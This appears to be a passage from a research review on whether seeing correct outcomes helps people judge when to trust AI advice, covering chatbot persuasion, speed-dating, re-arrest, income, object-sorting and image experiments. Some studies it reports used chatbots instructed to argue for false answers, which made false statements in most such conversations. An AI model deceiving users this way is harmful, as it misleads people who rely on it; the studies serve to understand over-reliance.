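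Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall, with 42% switching against 17%. When students had feedback, a good record also made bare hints more persuasive, and on the main measure the effect of the record did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. Students may therefore have learned how well the assistant's answers predicted the truth, as they might with any other signal, without building a relationship with it. However, a secondary measure, the change in confidence, gave weak evidence that the record mattered more in conversation.

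### What students noticed without feedback

Students without feedback still rejected some of the advice they heard. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they switched answers in 83% of disagreements with the always-right assistant and 53% of disagreements with the never-right one. They felt sure about these questions, so they often had some knowledge to draw on.

Jones and colleagues think the students were judging the particular claims rather than the assistant. The difference appeared in the first conversation, before the assistant had any record, when 88% switched if it argued for the truth and 54% if it argued for a falsehood. Experiment 3 found a similar difference in conversations without feedback (81% against 48%) but not with hints (25% against 32%). Defending a false answer in discussion seems to have exposed some of its weaknesses.

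This protection depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the suitable conversations from all four experiments and estimated that true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident, but only about one point among people who were 50% confident. However, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

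The students' doubts about individual claims had no visible effect on how they treated the assistant later. In Experiment 2, students rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the never-right one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, feedback is useful partly because it confirms suspicions people already have.

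Students did not learn from the feedback why an assistant was wrong. In Experiment 1, someone had told the assistant that was never right to argue for wrong answers. Students who had this assistant thought that explanation and honest error were about equally likely.

### Chatbots compared with human advisors

In Experiment 4, some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead of a chatbot. Jones and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and all the decision-makers got feedback. The final question was again one the decision-makers felt confident about, but the advisor was now correct in about half of cases.

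Across all the conversations, including those where the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisor 65% of the time. An advisor's record made a clear difference only for chatbots. In the final conversation, 90% of participants agreed with a chatbot that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

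One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Another is that the human advisors were poor at explaining answers they had not chosen. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned the advisors a side to argue. When the advisors argued for a true answer, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. A participant might learn that the advisor was right and still have a low opinion of the explanation.

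*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) gives some reason to prefer the second explanation. In the experiment, 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects with advice from a GPT model. Labeling the advice "AI chatbot" or "expert" made no significant difference to how much weight students gave it. If labels matter so little, the gap in Experiment 4 is probably due more to what the advisors wrote. However, all the advice in Zhang's experiment came from a machine, and labels may work differently when the advisor really is a person.

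### How the design affects the results

People at work can often use how frequently an assistant agrees with them as a clue to its accuracy. Jones and colleagues removed this clue from the first four conversations of their first three experiments. In every group, the assistant agreed with the student in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. The students' original answers were also right in two and wrong in two, so an assistant that was always right agreed with them as often as one that was always wrong.

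This is the extreme case of the agreement formula in the previous section. If q is 50%, agreement is 50% whatever the AI's accuracy. A worker who is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases would agree with an always-right assistant 70% of the time and with a never-right one 30% of the time, and could soon tell them apart. Earlier experiments found that people can sometimes judge advisors without feedback, so Experiments 2 and 3 probably overstate how much people depend on feedback when they know the subject well. The design is fairer for questions that people can't answer themselves. Participants got about half of all 30 questions right, so they would have learned almost nothing from agreement even if the experimenters had picked the questions at random.

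Other features make learning look easier than it would be with a real product. Four answers are enough to distinguish an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, but real assistants rarely differ that much. An assistant with 90% accuracy has a 66% chance of answering all four questions correctly, and one with 70% accuracy still has a 24% chance. Five conversations in one session may also not predict well the habits people form over months.

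The chatbots were also trying to mislead participants, and made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they argued for a wrong answer. A chatbot that is wrong by mistake might be easier to correct. Although they were instructed never to change sides, the chatbots conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood. Among participants who had disagreed with the chatbot, 8% adopted the answer it had argued for if it conceded, compared with 71% if it did not. GPT-5 never conceded in Experiment 4, so users can't count on newer models to back down from an assigned position.

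All the evidence on withholding feedback comes from psychology students at one American university. Experiment 4 had a broader sample, but every group received feedback. Professionals might be better at spotting errors in their own field. Students who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about specialists.

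### Payment and feedback together

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, which may have made them less careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were more likely to override AI advice when money was at stake, which improved their accuracy. The money did much less to restore their willingness to say they didn't know. When money was at stake, participants declined to answer 39% of the time without AI advice and only 7% with it.

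Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, combined payment with feedback. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

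Each person received both good and bad advice from the same chatbot, which is closer to normal use than an assistant that is always wrong. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and gave feedback after each question, expecting people to think harder and override more of the faulty answers. Payment and feedback together made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but faulty answers still reduced accuracy.

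It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from feedback, since money alone can make people override AI advice more often. Feedback could also probably teach people little about where the chatbot failed. The experimenters chose which answers would be faulty, so a mistake on one question did not necessarily mean that the chatbot would get similar questions wrong. A real chatbot may have lasting weaknesses, such as a type of calculation it often gets wrong. Feedback could help people learn those, but neither study tests this.

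### Feedback in everyday chatbot use

Jones and colleagues wanted to understand adults who choose to ask a chatbot about things they don't know. They cite figures showing that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT each week and that about 30% of messages relate to paid work. They also point to a difficulty beyond the late, ambiguous and missing outcomes described earlier. Someone who asks a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer is badly placed to notice a wrong reply.

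Many requests to chatbots also have no single correct answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote event plans and could use advice from an AI. The organiser of a real event can see whether it went well, but not how it would have gone with a different plan.

Some uses of chatbots give fast feedback. A programmer can run code within seconds of receiving it, and a cook learns the same evening whether a recipe works. This feedback can be incomplete, since code that runs may still contain an error that appears only with unusual data. But a person who uses a chatbot for such tasks every day could see far more outcomes than the students in Experiment 1, and might learn which requests the chatbot handles badly.

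People can also create their own feedback by checking an answer elsewhere, but they often don't. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which people working on logic problems frequently pasted the questions into a chatbot and accepted its output with little questioning. Few used it to check their own reasoning.

Teaching people about AI in general may not stop them from following wrong advice. The University of Warwick's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* summarises a study in which a brief course did not significantly change how often people followed wrong advice, but did make them reject correct advice more often. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had likewise read a warning that the advisor could be wrong and an instruction to think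 critically.

Even when people check a chatbot's advice, they may trust what they find less than participants trust the feedback in an experiment. Jones and colleagues showed the correct answer on the screen to participants, who had no reason to doubt it. A user who finds a website that contradicts the chatbot has to decide which to believe. Jones and colleagues leave open whether such uncertain evidence is enough to change how much people rely on a chatbot.

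## Experiments that give or withhold feedback on predictions

Many AI systems at work show the user a number instead of holding a conversation. A loan officer might see a 20% risk of default and can accept or adjust it. Researchers have also tested feedback with such systems. Most of these studies used ordinary statistical models that were right between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the time, so participants saw a more realistic mix of good and bad advice than Jones and colleagues' always-right and never-right chatbots gave. The results conflict, since feedback made people follow the AI more when they predicted second dates but less when they predicted re-arrests.

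### Speed dates: more trust than accuracy

Ahn and colleagues ran their speed-dating experiment twice, with 800 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific. They varied whether participants learned the outcome after each couple and how much of the AI's reasoning participants saw. About a third saw only the prediction. Another third also saw a bar chart of the facts that mattered most to the model overall, and the rest also saw a chart of what had driven its prediction for that couple. Ahn and colleagues expected both feedback and explanations to increase trust in the AI, and this trust to make participants more accurate because the AI was better at the task than people were.

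The experiments measured trust by the weight of advice. Feedback raised it by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Neither kind of explanation had a consistent effect, and explanations did not change the effect of feedback. Accuracy improved less than trust did. The average distance between a participant's final answer and the outcome fell by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second it fell by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

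Arithmetic explains part of this gap. If the AI's prediction is closer to the truth than the participant's on eight couples out of ten, and feedback moves every answer one percentage point towards the AI, the participant gains a point on eight couples and loses a point on two. The average error therefore falls by 0.6 points rather than 1. With the AI closer on only six couples out of ten, the same shift would reduce the average error by 0.2 points.

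Feedback moved participants closer to the AI's number, but it also raised the share of answers that overshot that number (from 8.5% to 21.3%) and the share that moved away from it (from 3.2% to 6.6%). Ahn and colleagues think accuracy improved so little because bolder answers produced both more near-perfect predictions and more large errors, which partly cancelled each other out.

They then looked at how predictions for one couple affected predictions for the next. If participants with feedback followed the AI on a couple and did worse as a result, they gave its next prediction less weight and tended to make a larger error. Participants without feedback did not lose trust in this way, since they didn't know the advice had hurt them. The reaction resembles the rule of going by the most recent result, with which the person in the worked example lost most of the benefit of feedback. An AI with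 79% accuracy is wrong about one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence against it. Ahn and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance, so the results are better treated as a plausible explanation than as a test of one.

### How the scoring rule affects the result

Ahn and colleagues paid participants according to squared error but judged their performance mainly by absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the outcome. A participant who correctly believes that a couple has a 75% chance of a second date minimises expected squared error by answering 75%, but minimises expected absolute error by answering 100%.

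| Measure of error | Expected error if they answer 75% | Expected error if they answer 100% | Effect of feedback, Experiment 1 | Effect of feedback, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.07 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Absolute | 0.38 | 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Square root of absolute | 0.59 | 0.25 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations, and a negative number means smaller errors. Participants do best under squared error by giving their honest belief, but absolute error rewards exaggeration, and the square root rewards it even more. The apparent benefit of feedback also grows from squared error to absolute error to the square root. By the measure that determined participants' pay, feedback produced no reliable improvement in either experiment, and the combined estimate is almost exactly zero.

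Ahn and colleagues agree that bolder answers account for the differences between the measures. But this weakens their explanation for the small gain in accuracy, at least for answers beyond the AI's number. If the AI usually leans the right way, going somewhat past its number reduces absolute error on average. In their fitted curve, the benefit of advice peaks at a weight of about 2, as when a participant starts at 50%, sees the AI predict 65% and answers 80%. Only answers more extreme than that, or moves away from the AI, would tend to cancel out the gains.

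Before collecting data, Ahn and colleagues had registered a different measure of performance, the chance that a participant gives a higher probability to a couple who had a second date than to a couple who did not. This measure depends only on how participants rank the couples, so exaggerating every answer doesn't change it. Feedback improved the ranking in the first experiment, seemed to worsen it in the second by an amount that could be chance, and made no clear difference when they combined the two. They replaced the measure because ten scored couples were too few to judge each participant's ranking accurately. That is a reasonable objection, but it leaves only weak evidence that feedback helped participants recognise promising couples.

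The distinction matters at work because many decisions there are yes or no. A manager who moves from 75% to 95% certainty that a candidate will do well would hire the candidate at either level.

The two experiments also gave feedback in different forms. In the first, after each couple, participants saw a table with their own score beside the AI's. If the couple met again, for instance, a guess of 51% earned 0.76 and the AI's 72% earned 0.92. In the second, participants saw only the outcome. The direct comparison may have helped participants in the first experiment, but the two groups came from different panels and other parts of the screen differed.

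Neither group had much chance to learn which couples the AI misjudged. By the last couple, a participant had seen at most eleven outcomes, about a third of the number in the worked example, and the couples differed in many more ways than A and B.

### Re-arrests: less reliance after feedback

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found the opposite effect on reliance. They recruited 862 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 493 who passed strict attention checks. Participants read descriptions of real defendants from Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years. They then saw the AI's prediction and could change their own.

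The study mainly tested whether people trust an AI more if it tends to agree with them. Fogliato and colleagues built two models that were each right about 66% of the time but disagreed on some defendants. The first phase had 15 cases, including ten hard ones on which the models made opposite predictions. By choosing which model's prediction to show, the experimenters made the AI agree with the participant on nine, five or one of the ten hard cases, depending on the group, without inventing any advice.

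About half the participants learned after each of these 15 cases whether the defendant had been rearrested. In the second phase, everyone judged another 15 defendants with advice from one of the models, and nobody saw the outcomes. This design tests whether the effect of feedback lasts after the feedback stops, which matters if an employer gives feedback only during training.

Earlier feedback reduced participants' reliance on the AI in later cases. Among participants whose AI had rarely agreed with them in the first phase, those who had received no feedback matched the AI's prediction on 76% of the later cases, compared with 66% for those who had received it. Participants with feedback were also less likely to switch to the AI's prediction after initially disagreeing with it, and they shifted their probability estimates less towards the AI's.

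One likely reason is that the AI was often wrong in the first phase. On each hard case, one model was right and the other wrong. Participants were right on about 45% of hard cases, so an AI that contradicted them on nine out of ten would be right on roughly 54%. On easy cases, both models gave their answer a probability of at least 70%, so if those probabilities were accurate, the AI would have been right on about 9 of all 15 cases. Participants who had read in the instructions that the model was "well-calibrated" may have expected it to be right more often.

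By the same estimate, however, participants got only about 8 of the 15 right themselves. The AI therefore did slightly better than they did in the results they saw, but they still later used it less than people who had seen no results.

Fogliato and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the groups with and without feedback. The formula for following advice at random gives a rough idea of how much accuracy might fall with lower reliance. With a 66%-accurate AI, someone who follows 76% of its predictions at random would be right 58% of the time, compared with 55% for someone who follows 66%. Participants who had learned when to ignore the AI could have avoided this drop or even improved, but the published results do not show whether they did.

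Feedback had a clearer benefit for confidence. Among participants who saw no outcomes, those whose AI agreed with them on five hard cases rated their confidence in their own ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those whose AI agreed on one. Agreement on nine cases seemed to raise confidence a little further. These participants had no good reason to feel more confident, because the experimenters controlled how often the AI agreed with them. When participants could see the outcomes, agreement had no detectable effect on their confidence.

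Agreement had less effect on what people did than on how they felt. Without feedback, participants whose AI had agreed with them on five cases were slightly more likely to switch to its answer later than those whose AI had agreed on one, but agreement on nine cases did not increase switching further. The experiment had 18 combinations of agreement, feedback and payment, with about 27 people in each, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

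### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The drop in reliance fits an older finding from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants had to decide whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a human. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing them make the same mistake.

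This shows that a person can see evidence that an algorithm is better and still draw the wrong conclusion. Feedback reveals the algorithm's mistakes as well as its successes, and the mistakes may be easier to remember. Someone who has never seen the algorithm's results may assume that it works.

However, participants in this experiment had to either rely on the algorithm completely or reject it, even if they had only a few doubts about it. In the speed-dating task, a person with the same doubts could move halfway towards its prediction. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Staff who can adjust a forecast may therefore react less strongly against the software after errors than staff who must choose between its answer and their own.

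In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting an algorithm's advice, including one that gave feedback on outcomes. People on Mechanical Turk predicted whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release or how risky loan applicants were. Almost every version of the advice made their predictions more accurate than no advice. But participants in every condition were poor at judging how accurate they or the algorithm were, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. If this was also true of those who received feedback, seeing outcomes was not enough to teach them when to trust the algorithm.

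Green and Chen studied laypeople and caution that judges and loan officers may behave differently. Their experiment is still useful for checking whether feedback leads directly to calibrated reliance, because they measured calibration separately from accuracy.

### What people learn about their own accuracy

To decide between their own answer and the AI's, people need to know how good both are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether feedback keeps people's confidence in themselves realistic. They gave 270 Americans eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone. Half learned after every prediction whether they were right, and the rest never did.

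The AI was right on 32 of its 40 cases, or 80%, and its average stated confidence was also about 80%. Participants working alone were right 64% of the time. They gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so any change in their confidence came from earlier cases, not from the AI's advice on the current case.

Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's 80%. Without feedback, the gap shrank by about half a standard deviation while they worked with the AI, and most of that change remained after the AI was gone. With feedback, the gap shrank by about a third of a standard deviation, and by the final stage any remaining difference from the start could have been due to chance. Seeing their own errors probably reminded people that they were less reliable than the AI, though the difference between the groups was small.

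About three-quarters of participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the shift toward the AI's confidence moved their own confidence further from their true accuracy. At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident than less accurate ones, but this relationship had disappeared by the second stage. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy were more likely to ignore correct advice, and their final decisions were less accurate.

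All the participants worked with the AI, so the experiment can't show how much their confidence would have changed through practice alone. Some may have felt more at ease with the task after 40 cases. The comparison between participants with and without feedback is more reliable, because the experiment assigned feedback at random.

Li and colleagues found no sign that participants became better at predicting incomes, even though half of them saw the correct answer up to 120 times. Feedback on this task seems to have affected people's opinion of their ability more than the ability itself. If the same is true of other tasks, teams that do better with feedback may do so because people use the AI differently, not because their own judgement improves.

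The study also contains evidence that participants and the AI made some of the same mistakes, which makes agreement a misleading guide to an AI's accuracy. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, at least 69% of first answers matched the AI's. If their errors had been independent, accuracies of 64% and 80% would have produced agreement of only about 58%.

The incentives in Li and colleagues' experiment are a problem because they gave participants a reason to override the AI. Participants earned a bonus for each stage in which they got more than 90% of cases right, but someone who always followed the AI would have scored exactly 80% and earned no bonus. Paying for each correct answer would have matched most jobs better.

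### Why feedback raises reliance in some experiments and lowers it in others

Three of the studies can be compared in some detail, although they measured reliance and accuracy in different ways.

| Study | Design | Number of trials | Effect of feedback on reliance | Effect of feedback on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 800 people predict second dates with a 79%-accurate AI | 12 with the AI, feedback after each or never | Weight of advice up by 0.30 standard deviations | Absolute error down by 0.16 standard deviations, no reliable change in squared error |
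| Ahn and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 711 people do the same task | 12 with the AI, feedback after each or never | Weight of advice up by 0.27 standard deviations | No reliable change in absolute or squared error |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 493 people predict re-arrest with a 66%-accurate AI | 15 with or without feedback, then 15 without | Later agreement down from 76% to 66% in the group whose AI had rarely agreed with them | Not reported |
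| Li and colleagues | 270 people predict income with an 80%-accurate AI | 40 alone, 40 with the AI, 40 alone, feedback throughout or never | Not reported, but self-confidence moved less towards the AI's | Team accuracy not compared, no improvement in people's own accuracy |

None of these studies reports whether feedback helped people follow the AI in the right cases. Feedback had opposite effects on reliance, measured as how much people used the AI overall. A simple explanation is that feedback leads people to base their reliance less on what they expected of the AI and more on what they see it do.

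For example, suppose two people each start with an expectation of an AI's accuracy that they weight as heavily as ten observed cases. One expects the AI to be right 60% of the time and then sees it get 12 out of 15 right, so their new estimate is (6 + 12) ÷ 25, or 72%. The other expects 85% and sees 9 out of 15, so their new estimate is (8.5 + 9) ÷ 25, or 70%. Feedback has raised the first person's trust in the AI and lowered the second's, leaving them with nearly the same estimate.

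This would explain much of the difference between the speed-dating and re-arrest experiments. Ahn and colleagues' AI had a good record. Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that one of their two models had to get wrong, and participants without feedback already agreed with the AI most of the time. The explanation also fits the chatbot experiments, where feedback raised trust in an assistant that had always been right and lowered trust in one that had always been wrong. But none of the studies measured beforehand how accurate people expected the AI to be, so the explanation remains a guess.

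Expectations alone can't easily explain why people watch an algorithm beat a human and then choose the human. Their behaviour suggests that they give the algorithm's mistakes more weight than its successes. Expectations and this uneven weighting may both affect trust, since feedback in the speed-dating experiments raised trust overall but reduced it after advice that had made a participant's answer worse. If so, the order of the results could matter as well as the total. An employee who sees a new system fail twice in the first week may stop using it before its better record becomes apparent, but may carry on if the same two failures come in the third month.

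## Experiments in which every participant sees the correct answers

The speed-dating, re-arrest and income experiments each had a group that never saw the outcomes. In many other experiments, everyone gets feedback because the researchers are studying something else, such as how the AI's errors affect the team. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), for example, 240 people each completed 30 trials. After each trial, they saw whether the AI had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. Of the 370 effects that Berger and colleagues collected, 94 came from experiments with feedback on every trial.

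When every participant sees the correct answers, researchers can compare early and late trials to see whether people improve, but they can't tell how much of the improvement depends on feedback. If accuracy rises from 60% in the first ten trials to 80% in the last ten, participants may have learned from the answers or just improved with practice. The effect of feedback is the difference between 80% and the final accuracy of a comparable group without feedback, which might have been 60% or 75%. If accuracy doesn't change, participants may still have learned, because tiredness can cancel out the gains.

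If researchers randomly assign people to different AIs and give everyone feedback, any systematic difference between the groups is due to the AI. However, that difference may not appear among people who never see the correct answers. A pattern of errors that is easy to learn from feedback is of little use to someone who can't find out which of the AI's answers were wrong.

### Sorting objects with Marvin

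Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this kind of learning with a computer game. Workers from Mechanical Turk inspected objects on a virtual assembly line and decided whether each was defective. Every round had four steps:

1. An object appeared, such as a small red circle.
2. An AI called Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective".
3. The worker either accepted the label or pressed a "Compute" button, which always produced the right answer but earned nothing.
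4. The game showed the worker the result and updated the score.

Participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.

The game generated the true labels at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defective object. But Marvin's errors followed a rule based on features the worker could see. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Other workers had equivalent rules with different features, such as red squares or blue circles, because some features might be easier to notice than others.

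This design partly makes up for the lack of a group without feedback. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion experiment by the same researchers, Marvin started with an accuracy of 80%, at which always accepting, always computing and accepting at random would all earn zero on average. Workers had no opinion of their own to compare with Marvin's, so they needed feedback to earn a reliable profit. This holds only because the game made workers' own knowledge useless, whereas a loan officer or a doctor can sometimes spot an AI's mistake without seeing the outcome.

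### How long the learning took

Bansal (2021) reports in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* that the workers' earnings moved closer to those of a perfect player as the game went on, and that most workers matched them within 100 rounds.

The researchers traced the decisions of one worker, who made most of her bad decisions before round 45. Marvin was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she learned to override Marvin on those. She then wrongly trusted Marvin on small blue circles several times before learning to override those as well. She made one more mistake on a small red circle and none after that, apparently having realised that colour didn't matter.

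An AI with 80% accuracy makes about nine mistakes in 45 rounds. One with 98% accuracy would take about 450 cases to make nine mistakes, and those mistakes might be weeks apart. Workers could therefore take longer than participants to find a pattern in the errors, even if they knew every outcome.

The published curves probably also make learning look faster than it was. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those dropped may have been trying but failing to find the rule. An employer estimating how quickly a similar mix of staff would learn would have to count the slow learners.

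### Simple errors and consistent errors

Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules (for example, red squares and small circles) than when they followed one. They also tended to earn less as the number of visible features rose from two to seven, which makes sense because more features mean more possible rules. If each feature has two values, objects with two features allow 4 rules that combine two features, while objects with seven allow 84.

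Workers earned more when the rule describing Marvin's errors named more features, which seems to contradict the advantage of simple rules. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. If all objects were equally common, a rule about small blue squares would cover half as many objects as a rule about blue squares, so Marvin would be wrong less often and blindly accepting its labels would cost workers less. They could then have earned more without understanding the errors any better.

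Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistently Marvin followed its rule. The third column in this table is calculated from the payoffs.

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the rule | Marvin's error rate on other objects | Average gain from accepting on other objects | Workers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved towards 100% correct |
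| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved, but workers often rejected correct labels |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Stayed close to 50% correct |

Some of the rejections in the third row may have been sensible, because Marvin correctly labeled 30% of the objects that fitted the rule. A worker who knew the rule would have overridden those correct labels too.

The last row is closest to a typical AI system, which makes some errors even on the kinds of case it handles well. Workers barely improved, although Marvin was right on 85% of one group of objects and only 15% of the other. A careful person could learn a much smaller gap from 30 answers in the earlier worked example, but these workers also had to find out which features mattered.

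They also had less reason to look. Accepting Marvin's label on objects it handled well earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so a worker who knew the rule but pressed "Compute" every time would have lost little. The results can't show how much of the failure was due to weaker incentives and how much to confusion.

### When an update changes the errors

The companion experiment lasted 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the first 75. For some workers, the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without the update. For others, the update raised Marvin's overall accuracy but introduced mistakes on objects it had previously labelled correctly, and they earned less than workers who kept the old version.

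Performance dropped after the disruptive update and then stabilised as workers learned the new pattern. They could learn it because they still saw the correct answers. Employees who received feedback only during initial training would rely on an outdated understanding of the AI after such an update.

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates with real data on re-offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained the old models on 200 examples and the replacements on 5,000. The replacements were better overall, but they were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old models had got right. Few commercial updates would increase the training data 25-fold, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption.

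### Learning what the AI's confidence means

Many AI systems display a confidence level with their answers, which could save users from working out a hidden rule. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants had 50 trials to learn how well an AI's stated confidence predicted whether its answer was correct.

| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
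|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, participants with the overconfident AI judged 62% of its wrong answers to be correct. By the last ten trials, that share had fallen to 19%, and they judged 92% of its right answers to be correct.

The last row most strongly suggests that feedback mattered. When high confidence was a sign of a wrong answer, participants began below 50%, presumably because they took the confidence at face value. They could hardly have learned to do the opposite just by getting used to the screen. But after 40 trials they had only partly reversed their rule, and still judged 35% of wrong answers to be correct.

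A worker who sees an AI's confidence but not the correct answers might keep performing at about the level participants showed early in the experiment. This would matter most with an overconfident AI, because participants started seven points lower with it than with the standard AI, though they eventually did as well with it.

Feedback may be of little use if the other information on the screen is unreliable. Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tried to predict an AI's decisions with the help of explanations. They had 20 training trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it. Participants beat chance by the seventh training trial when the explanations were fully correct, but never clearly beat it during training when the explanations were 85%, 70% or 55% correct.

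This feedback was about what the AI would decide, not whether its decision was right. An employer could provide it even in jobs where no one ever learns the correct answer, because the AI's output is always available. But an employee who can predict an AI's decisions perfectly may still not know which are mistakes.

### Close to the upper bound on everyday images

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) report one of the best results for people working with AI. In their experiment, 132 people from Mechanical Turk each sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants had AI help for 48 images, then none for 16, and went through this cycle four times.

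When help was available, the AI's suggestions appeared at the same time as the photograph. A grid of the categories showed the most likely ones in darker green. Participants submitted each answer by clicking a button for low, medium or high confidence. They then saw the correct category in blue and, if they were wrong, their own choice in red, with the AI's suggestions still on the screen.

Each participant worked with one of three AIs, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. People did better with each of the three than alone. With the least accurate AI, they achieved complementarity, because they did better than both the AI and people working alone. Copying that AI's answers would have lowered their accuracy.

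Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared these results with an upper bound, the share of images that either the person or the AI would have got right alone. For example, if each were right on 70 of 100 images and both were wrong on 15, the bound would be 85%. A participant choosing between the two answers would have to pick the correct one whenever only one was correct to reach the bound. Participants came close to it with all three AIs.

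The researchers suggest three reasons:

- People are good at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure.
- Having to state their confidence made them think about each decision.
- Feedback taught them how accurate the AI was and what its confidence meant.

The experiment can't separate these three reasons because all of them applied to every participant. Any one might have been enough to produce the result, or all three might have been necessary. Testing every combination would take eight groups, but adding one group without feedback would show whether seeing the answers was necessary.

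The existing data could partly test this. If participants learned about the AI from feedback, their advantage from using it should have grown over the four cycles, whereas they already had their skill with everyday images when they began. But the paper breaks down the results by amount of distortion and by confidence, not by progress through the session.

Participants can also do well on this task without learning anything about the AI. Someone who can't make out a blurry shape may recognise it as a bear once the AI suggests "bear", and may see straight away that "oven" is wrong. A lender can't check a prediction that a borrower will default in this way. Jobs such as sorting photographs of damaged goods may therefore be closer to the experiment than lending is, even if nobody tells the worker the correct answer.

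*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) provides evidence that familiarity can partly replace feedback. The 300 participants never saw the correct answers, but they could tell when the AI misidentified a familiar animal or shape. When the AI began making these mistakes, they also relied on it less for unfamiliar animals and shapes.

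Tejeda Lemus and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of delayed feedback separately.

### How trust follows the AI's record

An AI's latest result can affect how much people trust its next answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), participants rated their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Sixty people with at least an undergraduate degree answered science questions with two options, and 20 doctors chose among four diagnoses for a patient. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer and confidence, and then learned the correct answer.

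Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict the trust ratings from what had happened so far. One of their formulas starts with a score of 0 and updates it after each answer:

new score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest answer counts. If r is 0.2, four right answers raise the score from 0 to 0.59. One wrong answer lowers it to 0.27, and it takes three more right answers to get back above 0.59. The formula gives right and wrong answers the same weight, but a mistake lowers the score more when the score is high. So a sharp loss of trust after an error isn't enough to show that people hold algorithms to a harsher standard.

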